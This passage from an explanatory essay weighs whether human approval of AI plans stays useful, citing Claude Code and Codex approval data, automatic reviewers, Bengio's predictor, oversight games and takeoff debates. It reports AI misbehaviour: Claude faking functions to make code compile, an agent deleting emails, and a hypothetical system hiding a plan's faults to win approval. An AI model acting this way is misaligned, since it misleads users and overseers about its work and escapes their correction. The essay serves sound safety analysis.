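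Much of what Drexler describes already happens. Sumner's translation of Bun, for example, split a large job into bounded ones, with some copies of Claude writing code and others reviewing it. But each copy was an agent that pursued a goal while it worked, and Claude faked functions to get the program to compile. A bounded task can still go wrong in the ways that pursuing a goal goes wrong, though the damage is easier to contain.

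Drexler's argument is weakest when somebody connects the services. A short program that gets prices from the forecasting service, passes them to a planning service and carries out the resulting plan is an agent made of services, much like the one Tallinn described in 2011. The owner may also ask the electricity and rota services about a plan and forget to ask about food.

### Scientist AI

A service that forecasts harm could fill that gap if its forecasts are honest. Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, is trying to build one. He and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025 with two parts. One generates theories to explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help human researchers, help design later AI systems, or act as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause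 harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

This system is expected to become safer as it gets more computing power, which would be very attractive to a user much less capable than the system. Its training problem has only one best solution, the right probabilities, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. A planner, by contrast, can use more computing power to find more loopholes. To stop the system from influencing events through its own forecasts, people could have it predict what would happen if nobody read them.

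Yudkowsky objected to such designs in 2016, writing that an AI that only estimates probabilities might manage its own thinking badly because it can't choose its next thought based on what that thought would achieve. It would then be "safe but useless, much like a rock". In *Advanced nonagent*, he also warned of the opposite failure, in which a system that nobody built as a planner learns to plan internally because planning earns the best results in training.

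Bengio's team has since addressed that second danger. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that, on certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper assumes that such coordination is rare among the predictors from which training starts, and the training never directly rewards it. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop the system, explains how the training is meant to ensure this in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The developers teach the predictor to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and reward it for explaining data, never for the effects of its answers.

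This is the most developed argument for a very capable system without goals, but it is about a design. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the honest AI as something researchers were building. The result also depends on assumptions about training that may not hold for a real system.

The proof covers dangers that arise within the predictor, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* notes that people could still use the predictor as part of an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a system in which an agent proposes a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences, with independent verification and other controls around them. A strong planner that searches for the most profitable plan the predictor will pass is selecting for the predictor's mistakes, just as it selected for the owner's. This can happen even if the predictor is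 honest and its errors are uncoordinated, because the planner needs to find only one very profitable plan whose harm the predictor underestimates. Replacing the planner with a quantilizer would reduce this problem, with the drawback already described.

### Whether a safe system is still useful

Critics of limits argue that people want a smarter system for the plans they couldn't have thought of themselves, and that limits tend to exclude those plans. Supporters can reply that a limited task needs only limited powers. Both arguments are mostly right, but they apply to different tasks.

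A tight limit takes away little of the benefit when the benefit and the danger depend on different abilities. A system that factors numbers or proves theorems can be as intelligent as its makers like while sending the user only an answer she can check. In the bakery, the owner loses part of her saving on the cold room because of the mechanical stop, but she keeps the cheaper tariff and the new oven times.

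A ten-year strategy for a chain of bakeries is different, because it is valuable only if it changes what many people do, and those changes could also do harm. A limit on reach or side effects strict enough to rule out every disaster would also rule out most good strategies. The software experiment may have been a similar case, since the most thorough solutions were the most useful and also the only ones that could contain a planted fault.

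How much harm P3 can contain also depends on whether anyone foresaw it. A physical stop or a fixed budget can hold against a far more capable system if the system can't tamper with it, but it contains only the harms its designer foresaw. A quantilizer covers harms nobody foresaw, but only while the system stays fairly close to what trusted people would do. If the owner wants a plan that no trusted person would have proposed, in a field where nobody knows what could go wrong, neither kind of limit protects her from a mistaken approval.

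## Whether people keep the confirmation step

The approval step works only while the owner uses it, unlike the mechanical stop in the bakery's cold room, which works even if nobody thinks about it for years. She can switch the step off, answer requests without reading them, or buy a rival product that doesn't require approval. P4 is the premise that people keep the safeguards, and developers have begun to publish figures directly relevant to it.

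### Why asking becomes less worthwhile

A question costs the owner time, and it helps her only if the plan is harmful and she notices. Let p be the chance that a plan is harmful, r the share of harmful plans she refuses, H the cost of the harm, and c the cost of reading and answering. Asking her is worthwhile when

p × r × H > c

Suppose a harmful plan typically costs a user £500, she catches half of them, and answering each confirmation question takes two minutes of her time, worth 50p. If one plan in 100 is harmful, a question saves her £2.50 on average. If the system improves until only one plan in 1,000 is harmful, a question saves her 25p, and she would be better off without it. Her catch rate probably falls too, because the mistakes a better planner still makes tend to be hard to spot.

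Waiting for the user's approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as the system gets faster. If the system needs an hour to plan and carry out a task, a five-minute wait is about 8 per cent of the total. If a later version needs one minute, the same wait is about 83 per cent.

This reasoning is sound for ordinary losses, but it can mislead her badly about rare ones. Suppose one plan in 100,000 would kill a customer, and she values avoiding that at £2 million. If she would catch half of such plans, each question is worth £10 to her, or twenty times what it costs. But after 1,000 plans there is only about a 1 per cent chance that she has come across one, so her experience suggests that the questions waste her time. Some of the harm from poisoning a customer would also fall on other people, so she may drop the questions even if she knows the odds.

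### What people do with approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect checker would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

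The users' settings are stronger evidence that they want fewer questions. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules cover programs that will run any code the agent gives them, so the rules allow almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

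However, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them for approval. This is the most encouraging figure in the data for supporters of user-confirming AI, because they propose that people approve plans rather than a long series of commands. Users see a plan before the work starts, in language written for them to read, and they usually have an opinion about it. Anthropic doesn't say why people refused. Most of them probably wanted a different approach and had not spotted a danger, like the bakery owner who refused the 2 a.m. shifts but overlooked the custard. Still, the refusals show that people read at least some of the plans.

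Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from an Anthropic study of February 2026 that new users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By about 750 sessions the figure is over 40 per cent, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, but the rate at which users interrupt Claude also rises, from 5 to about 9 per cent.

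*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, describes the shift as gradual and suggests that trust builds steadily. It adds that some users may just be changing a default they never liked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

Interruption is a reasonable substitute for approval when harm builds up slowly. The owner could notice that the cold room was warming and lower the temperature before the custard spoiled. But interrupting the system wouldn't release her from a three-year electricity contract it had already signed.

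### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and they studied it in pilots and doctors long before language models existed. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group was less affected, but its accuracy still fell from about 82 per cent with right suggestions to about 45 per cent with wrong ones.

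Anthropic tested something closer to an approval step with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. So r depends on how often the system asks, and unnecessary requests make the approval step less useful.

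The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify removing the questions. An owner protecting her own business would probably do better. But even if she caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, she would miss more than half.

An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the checker alone.

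The published totals also show that the testers and the checker tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the checker caught (137 of 937) but about 5 per cent of those it missed (6 of 116). Six cases is a small number, but if the pattern is real, a human reviewer adds less to an automatic one than their separate catch rates would suggest.

### A program that answers for the user

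On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans. Anthropic says a second model checks each action that could do real damage before it runs, while Claude can read files and edit the user's own project without this check. If the second model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

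The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. The bakery owner doesn't have this protection, since most of what she reads comes from the system whose plan she is judging.

OpenAI gave its programming agent, Codex, a similar reviewer. It argued that a team of expert agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to open a website. Most of the agent's actions stay within a restricted environment and need no approval. According to OpenAI's post *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, the reviewer approves about 99 per cent of the rest. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the restrictions don't change. If the reviewer refuses an action, the agent must find a safer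 path or ask the user.

These reviewers may well be safer than the people they replace. Anthropic looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review. The two groups may have had different users and tasks, so automatic review may not explain the whole difference, but the figures make it hard to argue that removing the human always increases the danger.

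P4 therefore needs to specify which safeguard it refers to. Developers have kept, and probably strengthened, the checks that can block an action, but they have mostly stopped requiring the user's informed approval for single actions. These checks can't fully replace that approval, because a program can recognise that a command deletes a database, but only the owner knows whether she wants to be tied to one supplier for three years.

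In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the reviewer missed 17 per cent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic warned that the feature doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, where H in the formula is large, and it still recommended such review in August.

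### The pseudo-genie

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this kind of replacement on Arbital in 2015. Christiano described turning a "genie" that behaves safely with human involvement into what he called a pseudo-genie. Whenever the original would consult its user, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise it predicts what she would say and acts as if she had said it.

His weak claim about this design was that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if a prediction is inaccurate or the original genie would also have failed catastrophically. His strong claim was that, if the user behaves sensibly, a prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong to cause such a failure. If he is right, anyone who builds a safe AI that asks its user for confirmation also has a fairly clear way to remove most of the confirmation.

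The weak claim looks almost true by definition, since a system that predicts every answer correctly does whatever the original would have done. Yudkowsky (2015) largely accepted the claim, "so long as nothing goes wrong", but he thought the predictions would fail at the most critical moments for most systems worth building.

One difficulty is that people learn from the questions they answer. An owner who has answered 99 questions about her cold room knows a good deal about it by the hundredth. If the system simulates her first 99 answers instead, she reaches the hundredth question without that knowledge and may answer it differently.

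Yudkowsky also imagined ten barrels whose contents the user can see and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI predicts red for the tenth, which holds white ones. The user thinks the mistake is absurd, although the guess was reasonable given the AI's evidence. This is an objection to the strong claim, because a mistake that is obvious to the user may not be obvious to a careful forecaster. In the bakery, the owner might have approved nine changes to the flour store's temperature. A forecaster would expect her to approve a tenth change, in the cold room, but she might be horrified by it. Anthropic's reviewer made the same kind of mistake when it treated a loosely related remark as consent.

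Small errors can also add up. Suppose the user would give an important warning in about one round of questions out of 100. In any single round, the best prediction is that she won't give it. A system that always acts on the most likely answer will therefore never receive the warning, even though each prediction was reasonable. A designer could reduce this problem by having the system draw its predicted answers at random according to their probabilities. The warning would then come up about once in 100 rounds, though not necessarily when it matters.

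Even if most prediction errors would be as mild as Christiano expected, the case for asking the real user in unusual situations is strong, provided the system can recognise them. Yudkowsky wrote that humans should be kept involved precisely because a critical new case might arise in which the user and a good forecaster disagree.

### When to act and when to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) analyse a system that chooses at each step whether to act or to ask. At the same moment, the user chooses whether to trust the system or oversee it.

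| | User trusts | User oversees |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
| System asks | The proposed action runs | The user's check decides: keep, replace or shut down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the user can't stop a system that acts without asking. They chose this rule to find out when a system would have good reason to ask even if nobody could force it to.

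Their main result requires two conditions. The first is that the interests of the two sides are linked in a particular way, which makes the interaction a Markov potential game. Let s be the system's way of choosing between acting and asking, and h the user's way of choosing between trusting and overseeing. Each side's expected value then splits into a shared part Φ and a private part that its own choices can't affect:

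value to the system = Φ(s, h) + A(h)

value to the user = Φ(s, h) + B(s)

The second condition, called the ask-burden assumption, is that B doesn't fall when the system acts instead of asking, which means the user gets no private benefit from being asked.

Suppose the system switches from asking to acting in one situation and gains by it. Since h hasn't changed, A(h) hasn't either, so the whole gain comes from Φ. The user gets the same increase in Φ, and by the second condition B doesn't fall. Under these conditions, therefore, any extra independence that benefits the system can't leave the user worse off.

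The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its conditions. The simplest way to meet them is to give both sides the same score, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then close to a tautology, since any change that raises one side's score also raises the other's. The designer also has to list the unsafe actions. If warming the cold room isn't on the list, the system can stop asking about it, and the shared score rises even though customers still fall ill.

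Using the same shared score, Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe arrangement exists, there is a safe one that needs the least asking and overseeing. In that arrangement, neither side can save more effort by changing only its own behaviour without making the arrangement unsafe. So if a designer gets the score right, asking less need not conflict with safety.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the two sides' interests differ a little. Suppose each side's private interests change its reward by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. A switch from asking to acting that benefits the system can then reduce the user's total reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40. In the simpler of the paper's two experiments, one unsafe step carries a penalty of 50, so a small difference in interests over a long period can harm the user almost as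 much as an unsafe step.

In the other experiment, researchers trained two language models to play the system and the user in simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the system asked for confirmation in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. If ten steps in 1,000 were risky, the user would get about 49 questions, ten of them about risky steps. A user is much more likely to read the questions if one in five is important than if one in a hundred is. But the researchers had built the risks into both the tasks and the score, so the experiment doesn't show that a system would recognise a danger its designers had missed. It also doesn't show that a tired or bored person would respond properly when asked, because the user was a model.

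### Tallinn's master program

Even if a company sells only systems that report or ask before acting, its customers could turn them into agents. Tallinn called such designs inherently unstable because anyone could make a reporting system act by adding a main loop, which he described as "a trivial 'master' program". His example was a loop that repeatedly requests the best data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Someone could create such a loop on purpose, or a bug could create one.

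Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He and Tallinn also disagreed about the pressure on rival groups to cut waiting time. Karnofsky thought this pressure hardly mattered if the first reckless group would win anyway.

Events have since shown that he was wrong about how easy this is. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that put the model in a loop of this kind. It often got stuck or repeated the same steps, so connecting the loop was much easier than getting good work out of it. Bypassing the confirmation step in a user-confirming AI can be even simpler, because a script that always answers yes is enough unless a separate lock requires proof that a person is present.

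Karnofsky was also wrong about the temptation to drop the confirmation step, at least in the case he picked. Waymo's driverless taxis plan and follow routes while carrying paying passengers, and reasonable people build and ride in them. He could still say that no reasonable person would connect a powerful planner to a badly chosen goal without controls, and that Waymo spent years on testing. But the bakery owner's goal of cutting her bill is reasonable, and she can't spend years on testing.

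### Gwern's argument for agents

The best-known argument that people won't keep AI in an advisory role comes from the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. The word "want" in the title is a joke about incentives, and the argument doesn't require machines to want anything.

Its first premise is that an agent does better at any job that involves acting. A system that must describe each step and wait for a person is slower than one that takes the step itself, so whoever uses the agent has an economic advantage. This is clearly true where decisions are frequent and each is worth little, as in trading or running an oven. It is less convincing for decisions like opening a second bakery, where a day's delay hardly matters. Customers, insurers and courts may also want a person who is accountable for the result.

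Programming fits the first premise well. Anthropic reports that teams using automatic review complete about 25 per cent more code changes, though the teams that adopted it may already have been more productive. A company would have to give up this large advantage to keep a confirmation step that catches few dangerous commands.

Gwern argued for the second, more original premise, that agents will also be more intelligent, because thinking and learning involve actions too. A system has to choose which data to study, which experiment to run, how long to work on a problem and which tools to use. One that learns to make these choices well will do better, even at pure prediction, than one that passively processes whatever people give it.

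For several years this premise looked doubtful. The language models that made the greatest progress up to 2023 learned mainly by predicting human-written text that they had no part in choosing. Since late 2024, however, leading developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to choose their own reasoning steps and use tools, with large gains in mathematics and programming. The premise has therefore held up well, though passive learning from text was far more productive than it suggests.

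The objection is also weaker against user-confirming AI than against Karnofsky's tool. A user-confirming system can decide for itself what to calculate and which files to read, and ask only before taking steps that change something outside it. Mistral's Work divides actions roughly this way. Such a system keeps much of the advantage in Gwern's second premise and mainly loses the time it spends waiting for approval.

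Gwern concludes that a world with only advisory AI is unstable, because people who switch to agents will outcompete those who don't. This assumes that nothing counteracts the competition. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* disputes that assumption, arguing that a developer can choose how much autonomy an agent has separately from how capable it is. OpenAI made such a choice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't ask for approval reliably enough. But the company had a strong commercial reason to ship an agent that asks less often, and both it and Anthropic have moved routine approvals from people to programs. By late 2026 the evidence favoured Gwern on frequent, low-value approvals. It was much less clear for approval of whole plans, which Claude's users still reject quite often.

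### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Whether it matters that people approve less depends on how much checking the work still needs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. It treats capacity, meaning the understanding and resources available for oversight, as a separate quantity, because an organisation can have the capacity and not use it.

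The paper is about AI companies that automate their own research, but the distinction also applies to the bakery. Suppose that in January the system proposes 20 plans a week and each takes 15 minutes to check, or five hours in all. The owner has six hours and spends five, so there is no gap. By December the system makes fewer mistakes and each plan takes only six minutes to check, but there are now 200 plans a week, which need 20 hours. She still has six hours, but because nothing has gone wrong she spends only one. The gap is 19 hours. She could close five of those by using the rest of her time, but the other 14 require more people, better tools or fewer plans.

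A more capable system can widen or narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues point out that such a system may make fewer errors than people, and that its logs and automatic checking tools can make oversight easier. But it may also produce more work, make higher-stakes decisions and make errors that are harder to notice. People who no longer do the work themselves may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to check it. For example, the owner who hasn't drawn up a rota for two years may not remember which bakers can't work together.

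An approval rate can't measure this gap, but Chan and colleagues propose several better measures. A company could keep a list of what its AI systems may do at each level of human approval, which would show when it drops a safeguard. It could also record how much time people spend on oversight, and compare the share of AI-written work that turns out defective after different amounts of review. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, a careful check of a sample would show whether the drop in human review had let defects through.

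The owner could do something similar by paying a food inspector to examine a random sample of the plans that went through without her. If the inspector would recognise any dangerous plan and finds none in a sample of 300, the owner can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 is dangerous. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 100,000 is dangerous, she would need a sample of about 300,000, and the system would have to stay the same while it produced them.

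## Why the answer depends on sudden capability jumps

Few systems stay the same long enough to produce 300,000 plans for an inspector. The bakery owner's evidence usually comes from an earlier version of her system, so it protects her only if a serious fault in the next version would have appeared as a smaller fault in the earlier one. This condition holds if P5, the premise that failures show early in correctable form, is true.

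If P5 holds, nobody has to work out in advance how wide a capability gap approval can withstand. The owner can let the gap widen a little at a time and stop when small failures show that she is near the limit. If P5 is false, she has to know the limit before she reaches it, and nobody can tell her what it is. The argument behind P5 makes four claims:

- A system that would cause a disaster at a high level of capability causes smaller harm of the same kind at a lower level.
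- People notice the smaller harm and find its cause.
- They correct the fault before the system is capable enough to cause the disaster.
- The correction still works once the system is more capable.

Faster growth directly threatens only the claim that the correction arrives in time. The others can be false however slowly capability rises.

### Discontinuities, fast growth and thresholds

A discontinuity is a rise to a much higher level of capability with no working system in between. The bakery's supplier might replace the system overnight with one that was built by a new method and plans far better than any system tested before. With fast continuous growth, the system passes through every level in between but stays at each only briefly. The supplier might release a slightly better version every hour and reach the same level by Friday. Both count as capability jumps if people can't notice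 the effects and respond in time.

A system's behaviour can also change abruptly while its capability rises slowly. Suppose a developer rewards the system for every plan the owner approves. The system can win her approval by improving the plan or by writing a report that hides the plan's faults. To use invented numbers, improving the plan takes 10 units of computing effort, while hiding its faults takes 30 units at first and one unit less each month as the system learns more about her. After month 20, hiding faults takes less effort than improving the plan. A system that always chooses the option requiring less effort would then switch from improving plans to hiding their faults, although its skill has risen no faster than before. A real system would probably mix the two for a while, which would give her some warning.

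*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes an underlying quantity, such as intelligence, from the abilities people care about, such as being able to outwit humanity. The underlying quantity can rise smoothly while an AI switches from lacking such an ability to having it.

### How much warning is enough

A simple model, again only an illustration, shows how speed and warning are related. Small, correctable failures begin at one level of capability, and disaster becomes possible m points above it. Capability grows by r points a week, and people need t weeks to notice a failure, trace it and correct it. In that time the system gains r × t points, so gradual testing works only if

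r × t < m

Suppose m is 200 points and t is 10 weeks.

| How capability grows | Gain in 10 weeks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points every week | 50 | The correction arrives with 150 points to spare |
| A jump of 50 points every 10 weeks | 50 | The correction arrives before the next few jumps can do serious harm |
| 30 points every week | 300 | Disaster becomes possible after about 7 weeks |
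| One jump of 300 points | 300 | The system may skip the small failures altogether |

Steady growth of 30 points a week is more dangerous than a series of small jumps and nearly as dangerous as one large jump. The small failures still appear, but the correction comes three weeks too late.

The owner can improve her chances by refusing upgrades as soon as she notices a failure. If she takes four of the ten weeks to notice it, the system gains only 120 points before she freezes it, and she can then take as long as she likes to repair it. Being able to stop therefore helps her more than slightly slower growth would, but it depends on P4, because a rival who doesn't stop will put pressure on her to resume.

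Freezing the system doesn't help with harm that takes years to appear. Scientists warned about chlorofluorocarbons about 44 years (2,300 weeks) after manufacturers began using them. With a delay that long and a margin of 200 points, growth would have to stay below 0.09 points a week.

### Context change

The model assumes that there are small failures to find. In the 2013 discussion that MIRI published, Yudkowsky explained how a disaster could follow a long run of good results, with no small failures beforehand. He was willing to trust statistics about a fixed source of risk. If you draw 1,000 good balls from a well-mixed barrel, the chance that the next is bad is below one in 1,000. (Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, gives one in 1,002.) But if you test an AI 10,000 times in simulation and then release it into the world, the release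 isn't another draw from the same barrel. Yudkowsky called this a context change, a shift in conditions that makes earlier tests a poor guide to later behaviour.

His example was an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles, although its programmers think it is trying to make people happy. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, and it does so 10,000 times in a row. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, and covers everything with smiley faces. Its goal was the same throughout, but the programmers wrongly thought they had learned that goal from its behaviour.

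Steinhardt thought this was an "extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". The world changes all the time, he said, and a system that can't cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. If it depended on google.com, for instance, it would break when the address changed. Amodei added that many potentially dangerous systems might first make crippling mistakes about the world, and so never threaten anyone.

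Yudkowsky answered that an AI has to work in order to be safe but can work without being safe, because bad goals aren't exposed the way false beliefs are. A system with the false belief that objects fall upwards soon gets bad results, so its makers notice or it corrects itself. A system whose goal is smiles gets excellent results by its own standard, so its goal isn't corrected in this way.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, shows that a system can survive years of varied use and still fail this way. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, so a number in the software exceeded 32,767, the largest value that would fit in the space reserved for it. The guidance system shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The earlier flights had varied in many ways, but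 none had gained horizontal speed that fast. Steinhardt's reply is therefore a good reason to expect a system to withstand changes it has already been through in a milder form, but only weak evidence that it will withstand new kinds of change.

A user-confirming AI has some protection that the smiling example leaves out, because anyone would refuse a plan to cover the world with smiley faces if the system had to describe it. The owner is in more danger if the context change affects approval itself, as in month 21, when a misleading report becomes the easier way to please her. Her record of 20 good months, like the 10,000 happy people, is then evidence only from before the change.

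Yudkowsky told the others that he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size, which people could plot on neat charts. He would then trust civilization to handle the problem better. So he accepted that P5 would help a great deal if it were true.

### Learning from working systems

Karnofsky doubted that anyone would have to specify an AI's goals perfectly and then switch it on. He expected many opportunities for testing and discovery first, and thought people should use them. He thought the hard philosophical problems would still need solutions, but that the right place to work on them was a laboratory "where you're able to poke your AI" rather than pure theory. In his 2011 exchange with Tallinn, he had compared designing safety tools so early to designing Facebook before the internet was in use (Karnofsky and Tallinn). He also argued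 that better tools would make early work obsolete, since a narrow AI that was good at philosophy could quickly redo it.

Tallinn felt more like a patient with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing is worse than starting too early. Steinhardt, who often sided with Karnofsky, thought Yudkowsky's demand was reasonable. "Use humans to supervise the AI" is not yet a plan, because it leaves out how their supervision would change what the system values.

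Experience has supported Karnofsky's view of the value of working systems. A theorist in 2013 probably could not have predicted that an agent would delete emails because its software had left an instruction to wait out of a summary. Researchers learned this, and how readily people approve dangerous commands, by watching real systems and users. But his approach needs systems that are capable enough to show the important failures and too weak to make them irreversible. The range between those two levels of capability is the margin m, and if it is narrow, people will have to learn quickly.

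### Tallinn's three cases

One way to cross the margin quickly is for a system to improve itself. In May 2011 Tallinn sorted limited oracles into three cases.

In one case, the oracle can't predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. Tallinn thought such a system wasn't really more powerful than its creators, so there would be no takeoff (a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it).

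In another, the oracle predicts the effects of such changes better than its developers can, and makes the changes itself. Each change helps it find the next. Tallinn called this the classical hard takeoff, meaning one that leaves people no time to react.

In the remaining case, the oracle could find improvements but doesn't make them. Tallinn first assumed that some protective mechanism held it back. Karnofsky asked why it would need one, since a program that only prints predictions has no step that rewrites anything. Tallinn then changed his wording to allow for any reason the oracle might not make improvements, including a lack of "drive". He still thought this case unstable, because someone could use a master program that requests code improvements from the oracle and installs them.

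Karnofsky had prompted the classification by pointing out that a jump need not involve self-improvement. Once people understood how to make a machine do arithmetic, computers surpassed them at it practically overnight, without rewriting their own code. If people came to understand prediction equally well, a computer might surpass them at it just as quickly while still only reporting its predictions. Tallinn admitted that he hadn't considered this.

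They then disagreed about which route was more likely. Tallinn expected developers to use early versions of an AI to build later ones, because that was easier. Karnofsky replied that people had written the best chess programs themselves, and that no simulation of the world was good enough for a general system to learn by trial and error. His evidence is now out of date. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and language models have since acquired many skills that nobody programmed. But his main point still holds, because a sudden rise in predictive power first affects the person who reads the predictions and doesn't give the system any new way to act.

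Confirmation can also slow self-improvement. Suppose the bakery's system proposes upgrades to itself, each worth 20 points, and someone takes a week to review each one. Growth from these upgrades can't exceed 20 points a week, however quickly the system comes up with ideas, so the reviewer's pace limits r even if she doesn't understand the upgrades.

### Positions on takeoff

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress with the economist Robin Hanson. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes it, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or longer, and each invention makes others possible. Yudkowsky expected what the mathematician I. J. Good had in 1965 called an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine designs a better machine, which then designs an even better one.

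Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reduced much of the disagreement to one quantity. Let k be the further improvement that a system can make for each unit of improvement it has received. An initial gain of 10 points then leads to

10 × (1 + k + k² + …) = 10/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. The total is 20 points if k is 0.5 and 100 points if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small, smooth change in k can therefore separate a modest improvement from an explosion.

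His illustration was the first artificial nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago. In the reactor, k was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod six inches at a time. Each time, the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until the team shut the reaction down.

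k was then 1.0006, and the pile was manageable only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late. Without the late ones, k was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the growth that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds. Yudkowsky warned that he wasn't arguing by analogy from uranium to intelligence. Still, the same arithmetic applies to a person who approves each upgrade. The wait keeps growth at a human pace, but only if the system can't sustain its growth without approved upgrades. Fermi also understood his pile well enough to predict the threshold, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

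Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. If returns diminish quickly, there is an "intelligence fizzle". If k is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion", in which no single AI contributes much in a world of billions of people, so growth speeds up across the whole economy, which might double in a month to a year. He attributed this view to Hanson but cautioned that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. Yudkowsky defended the third outcome, an intelligence explosion. He argued that people have invested the gains from farming, science and computers in almost everything except larger or faster brains, while an AI could invest in its equivalent of a larger or faster brain.

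In Hanson's view, progress is gradual in the sense that no single system leaps ahead of the rest. But if the economy doubles every month, it grows about fivefold while a baker spends ten weeks tracing a fault.

Christiano also expects continuous progress. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be extraordinary, since it requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and at about 3 per cent output takes more than 20 years to double. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world very quickly, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that transforms it a little less quickly. This supports P5, because similar but weaker systems would be in wide use before a dangerous one and people could watch them fail, although it would not guarantee enough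 time to correct the failures.

Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, described a different kind of jump in 2022, called the "sharp left turn". He expected that at some point an AI's skills would begin to carry over to fields far from its training, but its good behaviour would not. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection never trained anyone to build rockets, but the abilities it produced were general enough to get people to the Moon. It also gave people desires that led to children, but less reliably once people had contraception. In Soares's account, the same event raises the system's capability and changes its context, so tests from before the turn can mislead people about both. The AI doesn't have to rewrite its own code for this to happen.

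### Whether the pessimistic case needs a jump

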